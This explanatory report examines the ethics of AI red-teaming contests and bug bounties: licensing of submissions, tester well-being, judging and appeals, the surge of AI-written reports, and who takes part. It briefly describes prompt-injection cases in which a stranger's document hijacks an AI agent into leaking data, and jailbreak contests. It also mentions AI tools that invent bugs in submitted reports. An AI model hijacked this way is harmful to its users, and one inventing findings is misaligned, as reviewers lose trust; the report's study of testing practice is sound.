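The objection was apparently to the new kind of AI and the company paying for it, rather than to AI training as such. iNaturalist had trained an image-recognition model on volunteers' photographs for years, and many volunteers found the model useful. iNaturalist also lets people choose a copyright licence for their photographs, but that choice gave them no say in whose money iNaturalist accepted.

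Unlike most AI testers, the volunteers could withdraw their contributions, because deleting an account also removed its records from the site. That gave the protest some force, but it also took data away from scientists who had nothing to do with the grant.

### Why organisers want broad licences

Safety data is most useful when it can be shared. If Nadia licensed her report to one company only to fix its own product, a platform might have to ask her again before sending the report to three other companies with the same flaw. Those companies' users would stay at risk in the meantime. Researchers also need to share the data behind a result so that others can check it.

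An organiser also cannot predict every good use of submissions. Someone who ran a chatbot contest in 2024 might not have thought of using the entries to test agents in 2026. Asking for consent again would be slow, and many entrants would have changed their email addresses or lost interest. If only 60% of 2,000 entrants replied and agreed, the organiser would lose the data from the other 800, perhaps including the most important attacks.

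These are good arguments for letting many people use the data for safety, but much weaker ones for letting one company use it for anything, because a broad licence permits an organiser to share a report without requiring it to. An organiser that relies on these arguments should be willing to write the safety purpose into the licence. It could ask for the right to use submissions for testing, research and protecting AI systems, and to pass them to others for the same purposes, then ask separately about any other use.

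### Purpose limits, notice and delayed release

A limit on how organisers may use submissions works only if it excludes some uses. "Improving our services" excludes very little, because a company can describe almost any new product as an improvement. That wording allowed HackerOne to train AI models. A more useful clause would rule out the specific uses that worry contributors. For example, a platform could promise not to train an agent that competes with its researchers unless they agree.

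Giving notice takes less effort and would have prevented most of the trouble over FrontierMath. Before contributors start work, an organiser should tell them who is paying, who will see the material and whether anyone plans to train on it or sell it. If a sponsor wants to stay anonymous for commercial reasons, the organiser can at least tell contributors that a sponsor has access to their work and let them decide whether that is acceptable. Notice afterwards is much less useful because contributors have already handed over the material.

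Delayed open release would return some of the benefit to the public. An organiser could keep the data to itself for a year, say, and then publish it. This fits citizen science standards and would still give sponsors a head start.

But a fixed release date is risky for attacks, because CAISI found that some attacks from the hijacking contest also worked on other models. Open release can also spoil a benchmark, since developers may train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. For dangerous material, an organiser could publish the results and give vetted researchers access to the rest. It should review the decision regularly, or a delayed release may never happen.

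### Withdrawal after training

An opt-out gives contributors a real choice only if they can use it before training starts. Suppose an organiser plans to train a filter on 10,000 submissions and tells contributors that it will finalise the data on 1 March. If a contributor opts out in February, the organiser leaves their report out. If 5% of the submissions are withdrawn this way, the filter still has 9,500 examples and will probably work almost as well.

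If she writes in April, the organiser can delete her report from its files, but the filter's weights already reflect it. Training mixes the influence of all the examples, so her report is not stored in any single place in the model. The reliable remedy is to retrain the filter without it. Researchers have developed faster methods, known as machine unlearning, but it is difficult to prove that they have removed every trace.

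An organiser could remove a report from a small filter by leaving it out the next time the filter is retrained, perhaps a few months later. But no developer is likely to repeat an expensive training run for a large language model because one tester has changed their mind. It would be more honest to explain this in the licence and set a deadline for withdrawal than to offer a right to withdraw that the organiser can't fully honour.

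Contributors should not have an unlimited right to withdraw either. If Nadia could make a company remove the fix for a flaw, or stop testing for it, her customers and many strangers would be less safe. It seems fair to let her withdraw her name and the text of her report from future datasets and training, while the company keeps what it needs to prevent the leak from recurring.

### A share of the revenue

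Sharing revenue is the most direct answer to the complaint that somebody else profits. It is also the hardest to carry out. If a security company earned $10 million a year from a filter and set aside 5% for contributors, it would have $500,000 to distribute. Divided equally among 23,000 people, that is about $22 each. Divided among three million attempts, it is about 17 cents per attempt. (The revenue and the percentage are invented.)

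Paying according to usefulness would be fairer, but it is difficult to tell which attacks improved the filter. One rare and clever attack might have improved it far more than a thousand near-identical ones. Working out which attacks helped, and finding people who entered under a pseudonym three years earlier, could use up much of the money.

Giving contributors a share makes more sense when an organiser sells a particular dataset to a particular buyer, because there is a price, a date and a list of the people whose work is in the dataset. The organiser could state in its terms that contributors will get, for example, 20% of any such sale.

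For filters and other products, the money would probably be better spent on paying future testers. The same $500,000 would have more than covered the estimated cost of paying everyone in the 2025 agent challenge $12 an hour. Earlier testers would not benefit unless they came back, but an organiser could offer them the first places.

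## Protecting testers from harmful material

Some testing exposes contributors to upsetting material. To find out whether a chatbot will write racist abuse, a tester has to ask for it much as a racist would, then read the answer and judge how bad it is. Nadia, the bookkeeper, can look for data leaks without seeing anything upsetting, but someone who tests for hate speech, sexual violence or encouragement of suicide may read little else for hours.

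### Reading harmful output and asking for it

Content moderators read similar material, and some have developed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Red-teamers also have to create it. Gillespie and colleagues describe how a tester takes on a persona, such as a harasser or a trafficker, works out what that person would try, and assesses the result. Some testers first study hateful groups to learn how they behave. This work can cause moral injury, the distress people feel when something they did or failed to do violates their own moral code.

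In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate content, label data or red-team AI systems, and interviewed 22. They found that the better people were at getting a model to produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. People who spent more hours a week on such material, or worked on it for longer without a break, tended to sleep worse (correlations of 0.36 and 0.43 respectively, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare.

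Only nine of the people surveyed were red-teamers, and only four did no other content work, so the survey is mostly about moderators and labellers. Red-teamers also had less exposure than the others, with a median of 15 hours a week. Not everyone finds the work distressing. When Anthropic measured the well-being of its crowdworkers in 2022, they felt positive about their red-teaming tasks.

### Lessons from four other professions

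In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that testers need better mental health support as a matter of workplace safety. They compare red-teaming with four professions that make similar demands.

| Profession | What it shares with red-teaming | What testers could borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Playing a malicious character | Leaving the role after a session, and discussing how it felt |
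| Therapists | Thinking about harm that never seems to end | Varied cases, and a sense of the wider purpose |
| Conflict photographers | Recording disturbing things | Personal limits on exposure, and knowing one's own signs of stress |
| Content moderators | Reviewing such material repeatedly | Smaller or muted media, peer support, and news of what the work achieved |

Actors leave a role by doing something to separate themselves from the character, which they call de-roling. Some actors who played seriously ill patients for medical trainees began to have similar symptoms. To avoid this, an actor might think of the character as a separate person, or use a different room to get out of the part. Pendse and colleagues suggest that testers who work at home could use a separate computer profile or chat application for testing. They also recommend debriefing, in which testers talk to one another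 about how playing the role felt. Non-disclosure agreements may not cover feelings, so testers from different companies could debrief together, but an organiser should confirm in writing that the agreements allow this.

Abusing a chatbot may distress a tester even though the chatbot isn't a person. The paper's best evidence is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. They knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress, which were weaker when they communicated with her only by text. The paper also cites slaughterhouse workers and soldiers who have killed, but these are much poorer comparisons because their victims are real.

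Pendse and colleagues collected no new data, so their proposals are reasonable guesses. A ritual that helps an actor who plays one part for weeks might do little for a tester, who may play several in an hour.

### Testing for prejudice against one's own group

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 South Koreans to test chatbots for prejudice against people like themselves. All had studied at universities outside the Seoul area, and many Koreans regard students and graduates of those universities as inferior.

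The researchers recruited participants through two online communities, one for professionals and one for students, and warned in the announcement that the material might be offensive. Of the 117 people who expressed interest, they excluded seven whose answers to a trauma questionnaire showed signs such as disturbed sleep, and gave those seven people information about counselling. The 20 participants each received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, including 45 minutes of testing. All were in a single group and answered the same psychological questions before and after the test.

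| Measure | Change after testing | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Regard for their own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | |

The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. If the changes followed a bell curve, an effect of 1.08 would mean that about 86% of participants became more distressed. The fall in regard for their own group was barely statistically significant, and with six measures it could easily be due to chance.

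Five participants had reactions that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support. These included a pounding heart, shame, and a feeling that the future might not turn out well. Some found prejudice from a chatbot harder to dismiss than prejudice from one person because they took it for the opinion of society, and one participant said "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me".

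Participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful. They used their own experience to decide what to ask next, and noticed prejudice that an outsider might miss. For instance, they objected to answers that took discrimination for granted and advised the person to overcome it, though someone else might have considered those answers helpful.

The study had no comparison group, so it isn't clear that its testers found more flaws than outsiders would have. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than other people did. That is evidence that the two groups judge answers differently, but it doesn't show that one group finds more flaws.

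Many participants also came away feeling competent and proud, and thought they understood AI's biases better. Most were willing to take part again, and 14 wanted sessions longer than 45 minutes. Nobody reported lasting distress, but the researchers did no long-term follow-up. Wanting a longer session is poor evidence that it would have been safe.

The study's definition of success may have added to the strain. An attempt counted as successful if the chatbot insulted the tester's own group, so people felt proud and hurt at once. One participant failed every time and felt ashamed of having tried so hard to make a chatbot call people like them inferior. Kim and colleagues suggest counting safe answers as achievements too. This would be kinder to testers, and organisers need a record of safe answers anyway to show that a model withstood the attempts.

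### Isolation and the assignment of sexual content

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, most of them at technology companies or universities. Testers often felt isolated because the colleagues who defended the product outnumbered them. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. One tester's boss hinted that they should let the defenders win.

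Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. Colleagues looked after one another or put up with the distress in silence. One tester said that "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health".

A woman at an e-commerce business said that men at first did most of the testing for AI-generated pornography, but some left or moved to other tasks after it affected their private lives. Managers thought women were more "stable" and less likely to quit, and gradually gave all the work to them. This is mainly one person's account, and the study included only one other woman, so it doesn't show how common the practice is. But it could easily happen elsewhere, because if an organiser moves the people who complain, the worst material ends up with those who feel least able to complain.

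Organisers could reduce this risk by asking each tester privately which subjects they will accept, sharing out the unpleasant ones, and checking whether one group is getting most of them. The same applies to race and religion. A red-teamer interviewed by Zhang and colleagues wanted a diverse team, but warned that repeatedly seeing insults about themselves could affect testers in the long term. Organisers can invite people to test for prejudice against their own group, but should not assume that they want to.

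### Care that a programme can offer

Before they consent, testers need to know what subjects the material covers, whether they will see text, images or video, and for how long. A warning that "some content may be offensive" gives them very little information. Kim and colleagues warned people in the recruitment announcement and explained the risks again just before the session.

A warning can't cover everything a model might produce, so testers also need the right to skip or stop a task. Kim and colleagues promised full payment to anyone who stopped early, and one participant stopped ten minutes before the end. The promise was cheap because the total pay for 20 people was only $760. If two of them had left at the start, paying them would have cost $76.

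Nobody has established how many hours of exposure to harmful material are safe, but short sessions with breaks are a sensible precaution. Testers can also watch videos without sound or view images in black and white, unless they need the sound or color to judge the content. One red-teamer quoted by Zhang and colleagues liked using a prepared list of prompts because it let them think "I didn't come up with this".

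All 67 people in Zhang and colleagues' survey had access to professional support, but only 48 had used it, including five of the nine red-teamers. According to Pendse and colleagues, some moderators worried that counsellors would report back to their employer or be traumatised by their stories. Support should therefore be confidential, independent of the organiser, and open to contractors and volunteers as well as staff.

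In an ethics review, a committee outside the research team examines the plan before anyone takes part, and can demand changes or refuse permission. The review board at KAIST, the Korean university where most of the team worked, approved Kim and colleagues' study. A certified counselling psychologist helped put the study's safety measures in place, and researchers trained in counselling watched for signs of distress. A committee reviewing a contest could ask whether entrants need to see the worst material.

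### A public event and two contests

The public red-teaming event at DEF CON in 2023 took more care than many to protect participants. AI Village, the organiser, explains in its *Generative Red Team Recap* that planning began with participants' safety. In an earlier trial, a model had responded to an innocent remark about someone's young children with a detailed story about a kidnapping. The organisers therefore avoided common triggers and had a therapist on call. They also dropped image generators, because they thought images had a much greater psychological impact than text.

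About 2,200 people attended the event, and nobody asked for the therapist. AI Village concluded that distress was probably not a concern with commercial text models. This may be right for a short visit to a supervised event, but Gillespie and colleagues warn that people may need a therapist even if nobody asks for one. They may be too embarrassed to ask, or their distress may start after they get home. A short questionnaire a week later would have given better evidence.

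Organisers can also choose milder subjects. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a US exercise with 457 enrolled participants, who tried to get bad meal advice, faulty travel plans and film spoilers from AI systems. A warning would still be useful, since harmful advice about food could upset someone who has had an eating disorder.

Because of the sensitive subject, Humane Intelligence's *Counter-terrorism Bias Bounty* was open only to adults and required entrants to read a waiver before signing up. Warning people about a risk before they join is good practice, but a waiver mainly protects the organiser. It does not by itself give testers a counsellor or a way to skip a task.

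Gray Swan also limits its Arena contests to adults. Two of its rules, which exist to keep the competition fair, could make it harder for entrants to protect themselves. Entrants must write every attempt by hand, so they cannot use a tool to distance themselves from the words. Unless a challenge has different rules, they may not discuss successful attacks until Gray Swan has awarded all the prizes, and a nervous entrant might think this forbids any conversation about the work. Gray Swan could easily make clear that entrants may talk about how the contest affects them.

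### Why contest entrants usually get less care than research subjects

The main reason is probably that contests rarely need an ethics committee's approval. US federal rules require a review mainly for research that the government funds or regulates, and they define research as systematic work meant to produce general knowledge. A company that holds a contest to fix its own product can usually argue that neither condition applies, even though the testers may be doing exactly what research subjects would do.

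Watching testers closely gets harder as their number grows. Kim and colleagues could watch 20 people for 45 minutes each. If each attempt took a minute, the entrants in Gray Swan's 2025 agent challenge spent roughly 30,000 hours on it, and watching them as closely would have taken about 15 years of full-time work. Warnings, breaks, a choice of subjects and a link to a counselling service are much easier to provide on that scale.

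Prizes also weaken the right to stop. A research subject who leaves early can still receive the full fee, but a contest entrant has no guaranteed fee. In the agent challenge, anyone who skipped even one target behaviour in a wave could not win that wave's $300 prizes. An organiser could let entrants swap a distressing target for another worth the same number of points.

### How little is known about which measures work

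No study has shown that any of these measures protects red-teamers. Kim and colleagues screened and warned their participants and monitored them during the test, and distress still rose. It might have risen further without these precautions, but the study had no comparison group without them. The meditation break and the debriefing came after the last questionnaire, so the results cannot show whether either helped.

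Respondents to Zhang and colleagues' survey rated "disconnecting" from work most useful, at 4.1 out of 5. Counselling, journaling and distracting activities each got 3.9. These ratings are opinions, mostly from people who were not red-teamers.

Pendse and colleagues cite a study of content moderators in which those who talked to co-workers, or had mental health services available, were less distressed. Using the services made no significant difference. The most distressed people are probably the most likely to seek counselling, so this result doesn't show that counselling is useless.

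A large contest could produce much better evidence. The organiser would give every entrant a warning and the right to stop, and would randomly choose half to do a de-roling exercise after each session. Detecting a fairly small difference of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 180 people per group, using the common rule of thumb of 16 ÷ d², where d is the difference in standard deviations. That is 360 people in total, far fewer than the almost 2,000 who entered the agent challenge.

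## Judging submissions, settling disputes and changing the rules

Even a safe and well-designed test can end badly for the tester if the organiser wrongly rejects the report. Organisers usually make the final decision on whether a report is valid and what it earns. Since early 2026, many of them have had more reports than their staff can comfortably read.

### How staff judge a report

When Nadia, the bookkeeper, reports that a stranger's document can make her AI agent leak data, staff try to reproduce the leak, decide how serious it is, check whether someone else reported it first and whether it is in scope, and set the reward.

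These decisions are fairly simple for most software bugs. A bug usually appears whenever someone follows the same steps, and two reports are duplicates if one change to the code fixes both. But an AI agent may leak the details in one attempt and refuse in the next, so one failed attempt to reproduce the leak proves little. Duplicates are also harder to recognise, because two differently worded documents might exploit the same weakness or two separate ones, and there is no faulty line of code to check.

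Staff often lack information as well. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the tester accessed it, and where the tester was, since local laws differ. Most reporting systems have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. A careful reporter includes these details, and the date, even if the form doesn't require them.

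Whether something counts as a flaw, and how serious it is, depends partly on the organiser's policy. If somebody else's text hijacks an agent, OpenAI's safety bounty treats that as a flaw in the agent. GitHub's May 2026 guidance for bounty hunters generally makes users responsible for content they choose to give an AI tool. Nadia's report could therefore earn money under OpenAI's rules, while GitHub could mark a similar report "Not Applicable", which may also lower her reputation score on HackerOne. GitHub hosts over 600 million repositories and can't vouch for them all. Still, people use agents to read things they haven't checked, so GitHub's rule seems a poor fit for agents.

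### What OpenAI's 50% rule asks of a reporter

OpenAI requires a hijack of this kind to work at least half the time, but doesn't specify in its announcement how many trials a reporter should run. A small sample can easily mislead. The table shows how often a flaw would succeed in at least half the trials.

| Trials | A flaw that really works 40% of the time | A flaw that really works 60% of the time |
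|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 83% |
| 20 | 24% | 87% |
| 50 | 10% | 94% |

With ten trials, Nadia has a 17% chance of wrongly concluding that a flaw with a 60% success rate doesn't qualify. If OpenAI's staff then run ten trials of their own, the flaw has only about a 70% chance of passing both tests. Fifty trials are much more reliable, but at three minutes each they would take her two and a half hours.

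A contributor should choose the number of trials in advance and report every result. Someone who runs 40 trials and sends in the best ten can make a rare failure look common. Staff should also check which version of the model the contributor tested, because an update could change the success rate before they review the report.

OpenAI could make the rule fairer by publishing the number of trials it expects. If it can confirm Nadia's results from its logs, it could also add them to its own results instead of starting again.

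### The OLMo exercise at DEF CON

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the best account of how a panel judges AI flaws. It covers the 2024 DEF CON contest in which Colin Shea-Blymyer won a prize. The 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They submitted 200 reports over two days and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

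The judges came from the Allen Institute and its partner on OLMo's safety, the UL Research Institutes. They assessed whether each reported flaw was significant, supported by the evidence, and in conflict with the model's documentation. The organisers had made ambitious claims in that documentation to give testers something to disprove. This made the judging less arbitrary, because testers could point to a written claim instead of arguing about what a good model should do.

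The panel still sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the tester had shown just one example of a known kind of failure. The panel wanted evidence that OLMo failed systematically. Many testers had never had to produce such evidence, and the organisers had given them little guidance beyond the three criteria.

The organisers were responsible for other problems. They had planned the event in three months and put together four software tools, none of which let testers label an answer as safe or harmful. While reading the reports, the judges discovered that the model's safety filter was more permissive than they had expected. Testers could not see this, so some were partly finding faults in the event's setup.

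Harm was also difficult to judge. Whether OLMo should have refused a request sometimes depended on why the user wanted the information. Some material, such as certain depictions of religious figures, is illegal or taboo in one culture and acceptable in another. The panel could consult legal and other specialists, but McGregor and colleagues warn that a product with a wider range of users would need more of them. They suggest that developers consider prohibiting any use for which they can't judge reports.

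On the first day, the panel introduced $50 awards for interesting single examples, alongside $500 for systematic failures. Testers sent in so many single jailbreaks that, at the end of the day, the panel stopped paying $50 for them.

One security engineer was frustrated when the panel rejected his single examples. He benefited from the $50 awards, but was frustrated again when the panel withdrew those awards for jailbreaks. After several conversations with the judges, he learned to show systematic failures. He won $2,350 in total, including two $500 awards and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early payments.

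His story supports paying something for partial findings, with a limit on how many each person can claim. It also shows how much talking to the judges helps. Volunteers acted as ombudspeople, taking the testers' side and helping them improve their reports. A log of every prompt and answer also helped, by making it hard for testers to hide the attempts in which the model had behaved well.

### The flood of AI-written reports

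Few organisers can give this much attention to each report. Rice (2026) reports in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* that HackerOne received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier. About a quarter were valid, a share that had held steady.

A steady share of valid reports can still mean much more wasted work. If a quarter were valid in both years, valid reports rose from about 6,700 to 11,700, and other reports from about 20,000 to 35,200. Those other reports probably included honest duplicates, but somebody still had to read them. Volume kept growing, and the third quarter of 2026 was HackerOne's busiest so far, according to Lee's *Navigating the AI Wave* (2026).

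Reviewers can reject nonsense quickly. Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, argues that the burdensome reports are those that look real and take a skilled person an hour to disprove. Ellis helped build the review queues at Bugcrowd, whose designers wanted never to dismiss a real vulnerability, so they gave every plausible report the benefit of the doubt. That is practical only while plausible but wrong reports are rare.

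Ellis gives figures from a talk about Microsoft's queue. The company now receives around 10,000 reports a month, ten times as many as before. At one point, staff found nothing to fix in 42% of them. That share has since fallen to 24%, or about 2,400 reports a month. An engineer needs at least an hour to confirm that a reported problem doesn't exist, and at that rate Microsoft needs about 15 full-time engineers for this work alone.

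Volunteers have no such staff. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular open-source project used to get two or three bug reports a week, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). Some projects now get hundreds at once. At two hours each, the low end of Robinson's range, 200 reports would take one person ten working weeks.

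Several programmes closed or became more restrictive. They mostly dealt with ordinary software bugs, but reports about AI flaws often go through the same platforms.

The first well-known bug bounty to close was that of curl, a free data-transfer tool used in billions of devices. It had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019. More than 15% of reports used to be real, but in 2025 fewer than 5% were. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive for "submitting made up lies", he wrote on his blog. HackerOne's figures showed no similar flood at comparable open-source programmes, such as those for Ruby and Node, where the number of reports had stayed mostly flat or declined slightly.

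GitHub kept its bounty open but made it less generous to newcomers. Under rates GitHub (2026) introduced on 27 July, a critical flaw earns $10,000 in the public programme and at least $30,000 in the invitation-only one. People without a good enough record on HackerOne can send up to four reports while they establish one. Qualifying for the invitation-only programme takes seven low-severity findings but only one critical finding, so a talented newcomer could receive the lower rate only once.

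On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty. It blamed automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). In March, Google had complained about reports of bugs that AI tools had invented (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). The programme's rewards had ranged from $100 to $31,337. Google still accepts reports of supply-chain problems, and its separate bounty for AI products remains open (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google has promised an update in early 2027 but has not given a reopening date.

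Ellis accepts such restrictions as a stopgap but thinks they are wrong in the long term, because a real vulnerability is a risk whoever finds it. This argument is persuasive for a company with spare engineers, but it is harder to ask a few volunteers to keep reading every submission until someone builds a better system.

### Better reports can mean more work

AI-assisted reports have become much better, at least at curl. In May 2025, Stenberg wrote that the project had never seen a valid security report made with AI help (quoted in Willison, 2025). By April 2026, according to Rice, he said that the junk reports had gone and that good ones were arriving faster than ever, almost all of them made with AI.

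The improvement did not reduce his workload. In *The pressure*, Stenberg describes getting more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and spending almost all his time on them. Halfway through one release cycle, curl already had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities to announce, a record for the project. He was worried about the health of his team, and his wife was worried about his health.

Quality probably improved because AI tools got better and because curl had stopped offering money, which probably drove away people who would send in anything for a chance of a reward. Microsoft still pays for reports, so its smaller share of empty reports is some evidence that better tools helped, although better filtering might also explain it. Across HackerOne, the share of reports that were valid stayed the same, but 32% of the valid reports described serious flaws, up from 26–28%.

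A sender's use of AI is therefore a poor reason to reject a report. At Wordfence, a company that protects WordPress websites, the share of reports whose senders said they had used AI rose from 16% to about 66% in a few months, according to its *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026). At that share, a programme that rejected every report made with AI would lose most of its reports.

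### What contributors owe reviewers

A contributor's main duty is to check a finding before sending it. GitHub welcomes AI tools but holds the human researcher responsible for accuracy, and HackerOne's code of conduct has a similar rule. For an AI flaw, this means the contributor runs the test personally and sends the real outputs. At DEF CON, spot checks of several reports showed that the testers' arguments did not match their data.

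Reports should also be short. GitHub asks for a summary, steps to reproduce the problem with evidence, and a statement of what an attacker could achieve. Pages of AI-generated background make the finding harder to spot. Contributors should read the scope before they start, and send one well-supported report rather than many speculative ones.

If a programme asks contributors whether they used AI, they should answer honestly. But organisers can easily punish honesty by accident. In 2025 the curl project began asking this question and warned that anyone who said yes could expect a stream of follow-up questions, which a dishonest reporter could avoid by saying no. Organisers would probably get more truthful answers if they asked everyone for the same proof and used the answers about AI use only for statistics.

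### Changing the rules while people wait

The surge in reports has shown that organisers need to be able to change their terms, but it is hard to decide what they owe people who have already done the work. GitHub applied its new rates only to reports made on or after 27 July, and Google's freeze did not affect earlier reports. When OpenAI raised its rates, it also topped up some recent awards.

The Internet Bug Bounty was less able to protect people in this position. This programme, hosted by HackerOne, pays for reports of flaws in open-source software that much of the internet relies on. It has operated since 2013 and depends on pooled contributions, according to FireBounty's directory entry *Internet Bug Bounty* (2021). On 27 March 2026, it paused new submissions, citing the growth of AI-assisted discovery and the balance between finding flaws and fixing them. Node.js, a volunteer project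 with no bounty budget of its own, then stopped paying for reports.

A pause on new submissions can also hurt people who found a flaw long before the pause. Under curl's former rules, finders could ask the Internet Bug Bounty for money only after the project had fixed and announced the vulnerability. If someone reported a flaw in February to a project with a similar rule, and the project announced the fix in April, they might have had nowhere to claim the reward.

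The programme's 2019 policy, as FireBounty recorded it, left awards entirely to the panel's discretion and said they could depend on "current submission volume and available budget". This wording would probably allow the panel to reduce or refuse a reward for a report that was already awaiting a decision.

Cutting a reward can be unfair even though the clause gave contributors fair warning and a fund that relies on contributions can't spend money it doesn't have. By the time a reward is due, the finder has done the work and the project has used it. The finder can't withdraw the report or predict how many other people will send in reports that month. If the project cuts pending rewards, earlier contributors lose money because later ones sent in more reports than the fund could cover.

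A better rule would be to set the reward on the day someone first reports the flaw to the project, and to keep enough money in reserve to cover pending reports. If 100 reports are waiting, a quarter usually prove valid, and the average reward is $2,000, the fund should hold back $50,000. If it can't, it should stop accepting new reports until it has more money.

### Ways to challenge a decision

Many programmes make the organiser's decision final. This is cheap and quick, and seems reasonable for a $50 award. But with a $30,000 award, a tester can do little about a mistaken decision except complain in public, which a secrecy clause may forbid.

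Mistakes also hurt the organiser. Rejecting a real flaw leaves users exposed and, as Ellis points out, teaches the finder that reporting isn't worth the effort. This is a growing concern because AI agents now handle nearly half of HackerOne's reports and close those they consider spam, duplicates or otherwise clear-cut. Lee writes that the agents match or beat human accuracy on these simpler decisions, but gives no error rate. If the agents closed 20,000 reports a month and were right 99% of the time, they would wrongly close 200.

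On HackerOne, a person reviews an automatically closed report if the researcher comments on it. Other platforms should do the same, since an honest tester only has to write one sentence.

Either side can also ask HackerOne for mediation, a spokesperson told the security researcher Ax Sharma. A mediator can clear up a misunderstanding, such as a reviewer testing the wrong version of a model. But HackerOne's customers pay for the service, and a tester who disputes a decision by HackerOne's own triage reviewers is appealing to another team under the same manager, Lee.

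An outside appeal would be more independent, and Fairwork's standard for online work calls for one. But offering it for every rejected report would be expensive. If people had appealed only 2% of the roughly 35,200 reports that HackerOne did not count as valid in March, outside reviewers would have had about 700 cases that month.

Organisers could limit outside appeals to cases where staff have reproduced the behaviour but disagree with the tester about its severity, its scope or who reported it first. This would exclude made-up reports, which staff could not reproduce, and still cover the decisions in which an organiser can save money by interpreting its own rules narrowly.

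Published reasons help people who never appeal. Stenberg wants curl to publish every report, including the incorrect ones, once the team has dealt with it, and McGregor and colleagues suggest showing testers examples of successful and perhaps unsuccessful reports. This would help testers estimate their chances and let outsiders see whether a programme treats similar reports alike. An AI company would have to leave out some details, because a jailbreak that is out of scope may still work. It should also leave out the names of people who made honest mistakes. Curl's policy of publicly ridiculing people who submit AI junk may deter spammers, but it could also frighten off nervous beginners.

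Contributors can also judge organisers. The researchers Lilly Irani and Six Silberman built Turkopticon, which lets workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rate clients on pay, fairness, speed of payment and communication. Workers can check the ratings before accepting a task. A similar site for AI testing could show how long each programme takes to reply, how often it pays and whether it has ever cut a pending reward.

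Ratings can't overturn a decision. A spammer might also leave a bad rating out of spite, so the site would need proof that anyone leaving a rating had submitted a report. It should rate organisations and not the individuals who judge reports, who already get a lot of abuse from angry bounty hunters. Private programmes would be the hardest to rate, unless their non-disclosure agreements let testers talk about how the organiser treated them.

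## How terms shape who takes part

A site that rated organisers would mostly help people who could already choose between programmes. Others never have that choice because of where they live, what they can prove about themselves or how much free time they have. Organisers rarely count the people who don't take part, so most of the evidence comes from participants.

### DEF CON 2023

About 2,500 people queued at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas before its public red-teaming event opened in August 2023. Over the next two and a half days, 2,244 people took part, according to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*. They tested models from eight developers, which Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists as Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI.

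The AI challenge at DEF CON had generous entry terms. Each participant got a 50-minute slot, a laptop and a randomly chosen model, according to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*. Participants didn't need a subscription or a record of past findings, but they had to get to Las Vegas. SeedAI, one of the organisers, flew in 220 students from 18 states, who made up about a tenth of the participants. David Karnowski, a community-college student, went to DEF CON specifically for the challenge (Michigan Public, 2023).

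The organisers' statistics cover messages and scores but not participants' ages, jobs or nationalities. Most of the other 2,000 or so were presumably at DEF CON anyway, so the event mainly reached people who already go to hacker conferences. The White House's *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) called the event a prototype for future ones. Later organisers could improve on it more easily if they knew whom it had missed.

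An online contest held the same year reached further. About 2,800 people from more than 50 countries wrote 600,000 prompts for it, according to *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023). Not having to travel probably helped people take part, though the two events also differed in other ways.

### The US exercise of 2024

In September and October 2024, Humane Intelligence held an online exercise with NIST. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol, and 457 people did. The organisers invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as engineers.

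They then picked a team for an in-person exercise from the 30 highest scorers, so fewer than 7% of those enrolled can have reached the second stage. Kennedy and colleagues describe the team as coming from a broad range of backgrounds, cultures and disciplines, but their paper gives no breakdown of the team or of those enrolled, nor the number of enrolled people who tested anything. Choosing by score is fair in one sense, but it favours people who had the most time to practise.

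Kennedy and colleagues conclude that public exercises can draw on the diversity of a whole country, and that most countries or regions that develop AI could hold them. Several of them worked for Humane Intelligence, so they were partly judging their own event. The exercise shows that open enrolment is feasible, but to show that it produces a varied group, the organisers would have to publish who enrolled and who dropped out. NIST's official report (2025) concludes that red teaming can usefully be combined with other kinds of testing, which is a separate question from who took part.

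### Members, entrants and regulars

The size of a community can be a poor guide to how many people will test a particular system. Gray Swan's Arena had about 6,600 members in October 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 464 people, about 7% of that number, took part in the Arena's contest on hijacking AI agents in late 2025. The Arena has since grown, and Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* advertises more than 23,000 people in it.

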